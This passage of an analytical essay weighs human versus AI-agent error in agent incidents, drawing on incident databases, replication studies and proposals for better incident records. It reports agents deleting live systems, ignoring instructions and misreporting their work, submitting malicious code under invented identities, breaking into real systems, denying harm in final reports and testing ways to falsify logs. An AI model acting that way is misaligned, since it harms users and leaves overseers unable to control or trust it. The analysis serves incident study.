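|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent's decision is the cause | 0 | 0% |
| Unchecked authority, if people always granted too much | 21 | 29% |
| Wrong target as well, if people's setup or instructions always misled the agent | 44 | 61% |

None of these figures is an estimate. The last row is calculated as if every such case involved a human error, but it leaves out the incidents that never qualified. Because the agent still made a harmful choice in all 72, many of the 44 would be joint accidents that a better agent could have prevented.

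### Three disputed attributions

In mid-December 2025, a service in Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times account, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as an engineer and could act without the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

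Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

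Both accounts could be true, since the press sources described the last action and Amazon described an earlier error that made it possible. But "user error" is a poor name for that earlier error. An access setting that gives an engineer too much power is a latent error, and whoever manages access may be more responsible for it than the engineer. Amazon adopted an organizational remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

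Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might have been less likely to do it. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt this incident too, and GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 runs. This result doesn't show how likely Kiro was to delete the environment, because public reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The engineer's instructions might have made the deletion look sensible, or Kiro might have been running a worse model.

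Amazon's account of later outages also changed. Nolan reports that an internal document for a March 2026 meeting first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. An analyst would have recorded AI as a cause from the first draft but not from the public statement.

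The user is much harder to blame in the Replit case, having repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent made changes anyway and misreported what it had done. Replit's setup also let an agent doing development work reach live data. Repeating an instruction may not help much in such cases. When Wang, Alam and colleagues restated the rule in the user's message, harm still occurred in 67 to 80 percent of the runs they had chosen for being failure-prone.

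A proof about a single component could have helped in this case. An engineer can specify that nothing in the development environment may write to the live database, then prove that the access software enforces this rule. The agent could still have acted against its user's instructions, but the live records would have survived.

The third case concerns a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that an "unsupervised AI agent" had deleted the edit of an entire season weeks before its release. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. They dropped the incident because the report conflicted with the source. That was reasonable in a study of agents' decisions, but it removed a case of reported human error from the sample. It is also unclear whether "human error" here means, for example, one person's wrong command or the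 absence of a working backup.

Investigators who stop at the last action before an accident tend to blame the pilot in aviation, but they tend to blame the AI agent when it acted last. A company that sells the agent has a reason to trace the causes back to a person and stop there. The share of AI incidents attributed to human error may therefore be too low in one collection of records and too high in another, and neither figure is directly comparable with the 70 to 80 percent for aviation.

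### A test with the safeguards off

A test in July 2026 shows that even careful investigators may be unable to determine whether to attribute an incident to people or to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wanted to measure AI agents' maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developer's filters for cyberattacks.

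One agent found a real software project with a name similar to its simulated target's. It submitted malicious code to the project in an attempt to get it installed on systems connected to the target. It then invented online identities to support the change, and kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept it even after the code had been identified as malicious.

Lu and Bengio place the deception at the model level, and the agents' ability to create accounts and contact real people at the level of the surrounding system. They assign some failures to both levels, such as the unclear limits on what the agent was authorized to attack. The agent could not have reached the maintainer without internet access, and a model that kept to its assigned target would have left the maintainer alone even with access. This was a joint failure, though the testers' part was a deliberate decision and may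 have been reasonable.

Human error was plainer in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Evaluators told agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected. The agents broke into the systems of three organizations. One older model continued after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped in another of the incidents. The situations differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a better model can limit the damage from a human configuration mistake.

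### Failures between people and agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents by what went wrong between the person and the machine, rather than assigning each incident to one or the other. The incidents came from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and the researchers defined "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved at every step. In the other 242, the agent worked on its own between points of human involvement.

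Their taxonomy, also from November, has 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, agents went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no useful chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely on its own. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access key that somebody had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed it to delete live data.

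Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the form of a failure depends heavily on how a deployer configures the agent: how much it does between checks, whether a check comes before the important step, and whether anyone can undo the result. They list several ways in which an approval step can fail:

- The agent skips it.
- The one operation that matters has no such step.
- The agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to provide the check.
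- People approve without looking.

They put Kiro in the third group because it inherited an engineer's permissions and so bypassed the requirement for two people to sign off. On this reading, whoever designed the approval process is mainly responsible for the outage, and neither "user error" nor "AI error" conveys that.

When the two lead researchers coded the same incidents separately, they agreed well on the kinds of failure (kappa 0.74 to 0.93). As with HFACS, this shows that they applied the labels consistently, not that the underlying reports were right. They also checked 280 sampled records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in all.

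Most HFACS categories describe people or their organizations, though some cover the environment. By contrast, most of the taxonomy's 12 kinds of failure describe something the agent did wrong or something that users could not see, stop or undo. The taxonomy has a category for over-reliance on the agent, but none for a user who gives a clear but mistaken instruction. The researchers also excluded incidents in which the agent caused no failure. The clerk's payment would therefore be hard to classify, and its absence from the 695 incidents is not evidence that such payments are rare.

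### Whether the agents are reliable enough

According to the argument about AI, users' errors will stand out once the components seldom fail. Agents still fail often in tests built around a known hazard, at rates of 18 to 33 percent in ROGUE-AI. Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts turned off. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 runs across ten rebuilt incidents, with all three in the same incident.

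An invented example shows how such failures could change the users' share. Suppose users give a harmful instruction in 1 task out of 200, and users' and agents' failures never overlap and do equal harm.

| Agent | Harm from the user | Harm from the agent | User share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 1 task out of 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 83% |
| Fails in 1 task out of 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 33% |
| Fails in 1 task out of 10 | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |

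Users are equally careless in every row, so their share of incidents depends almost entirely on the agent, just as the human share in the naval record depended on how quickly mechanical failures disappeared.

The ROGUE-AI tests can't show which row is most accurate, because every scene contains a hazard and hazards are probably much rarer in ordinary tasks. The tests also don't measure how often users give harmful instructions.

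Wang, Alam and colleagues later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of their replications. It caused harm in 12 percent of runs with the hazard, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models, so newer models may be getting better at detecting hazards.

Yet the choice of model explained only 2 percent of the variation in harm among the original five models, while differences between the replications explained 75 percent. The task and surroundings that people set up mattered far more than which company's model they used, though the five models may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. An organization that wants fewer incidents may gain more by keeping live data out of an agent's reach than by changing models. The result also suggests that deployers' errors will become visible in the records before users' errors do.

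### A record that could answer the question

Public databases leave out most of what an investigator would need to separate these causes. They rely largely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which rarely include the conversation before the harmful action. If the user made a mistake, it is often in that conversation.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed a fuller report, partly modelled on HFACS. It sorts causes into system factors, which come from how developers built and trained the agent; contextual factors, which come from its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, which come from how it noticed, understood, decided or acted. The researchers recommend that incident reports identify the exact version of the system and describe its tools. They also want developers and deployers to keep material that is more sensitive, including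 users' requests and the model's reasoning, and give it to investigators on request.

The proposal would help a great deal, but its categories focus on the agent. It treats an unclear request or an excessive permission as part of the agent's context, so an analyst could complete the whole form without deciding whether the user had made an error. Measuring how much user error contributes to incidents would require more entries.

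| What to record | What it would help decide |
|---|---|
| The user's full instructions, and what the user says they meant | Whether the instruction was wrong, vague or clear |
| Each permission, who granted it and when, and whether it was a default | Whether a latent error belongs to the user, the deployer or the developer |
| Each request for approval, what it showed and how the person answered | Whether the user approved carelessly or had misleading information |
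| The number of actions between the last human input and the harm | Whether anyone had a chance to intervene |
| The model version and the tool outputs it saw | Whether the agent should have noticed the hazard |
| Whether anyone could undo the result, and who suffered from it | How much harm the error did, and to whom |

The software around the agent has to produce this record, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In the ROGUE-AI tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Agents may also interfere with the logs. According to Lu and Bengio, about 7 percent of the agents examined after OpenAI's July escape had tested, on a small scale, a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run.

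Approvals especially need a fixed format. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks logs for broken rules, such as a payment above an agreed limit, and compensates the user. With ordinary logs, the system detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8 percent when the software recorded approvals and other security information as separate, structured entries. False alarms rose only from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. A structured entry can show that a person approved a specific payment to a specific account, but not that the person read the account number.

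Companies would also have to keep some of these records for longer. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange for no storage. If a user grants a permission in March and an agent misuses it to delete data in June, a 30-day log will show the deletion but will no longer include the user granting the permission. A permanent history of permissions would take little space and reveal much less about users than their conversations do.

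With such records, investigators could extend ROGUE-AI's method to people. They would replay an incident with the user's mistake corrected, then with the agent's mistake corrected, and repeat each replay several times because agents vary from run to run.

| Harm after correcting only the user's mistake | Harm after correcting only the agent's mistake | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Remains | Human error only |
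| Remains | Disappears | Agent failure only |
| Disappears | Disappears | Joint failure |
| Remains | Remains | Another cause, or either mistake was enough |

Wang, Alam and colleagues have already done something close to the first of these replays. They replayed 208 harmful runs from the harmful step, changing one thing at a time. In 63 of them (30 percent), removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. This percentage doesn't measure the users' share of the blame, because the researchers wrote the tasks from public reports, and a request can lead to harm without being a mistake. In many runs, another change, such as a warning about the hazard, also halved the harm.

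Finally, the incidents would have to come from a random sample of all sessions, including those that nobody complained about. If 1 session in 10,000 ended in real harm, a million sessions would contain about 100 incidents, enough to estimate the users' share to within about 10 percentage points. Companies already record sessions on this scale, and software could pick out likely incidents for people to review. The software would have to search for agents that obeyed a bad instruction as well as agents that ignored a good one.
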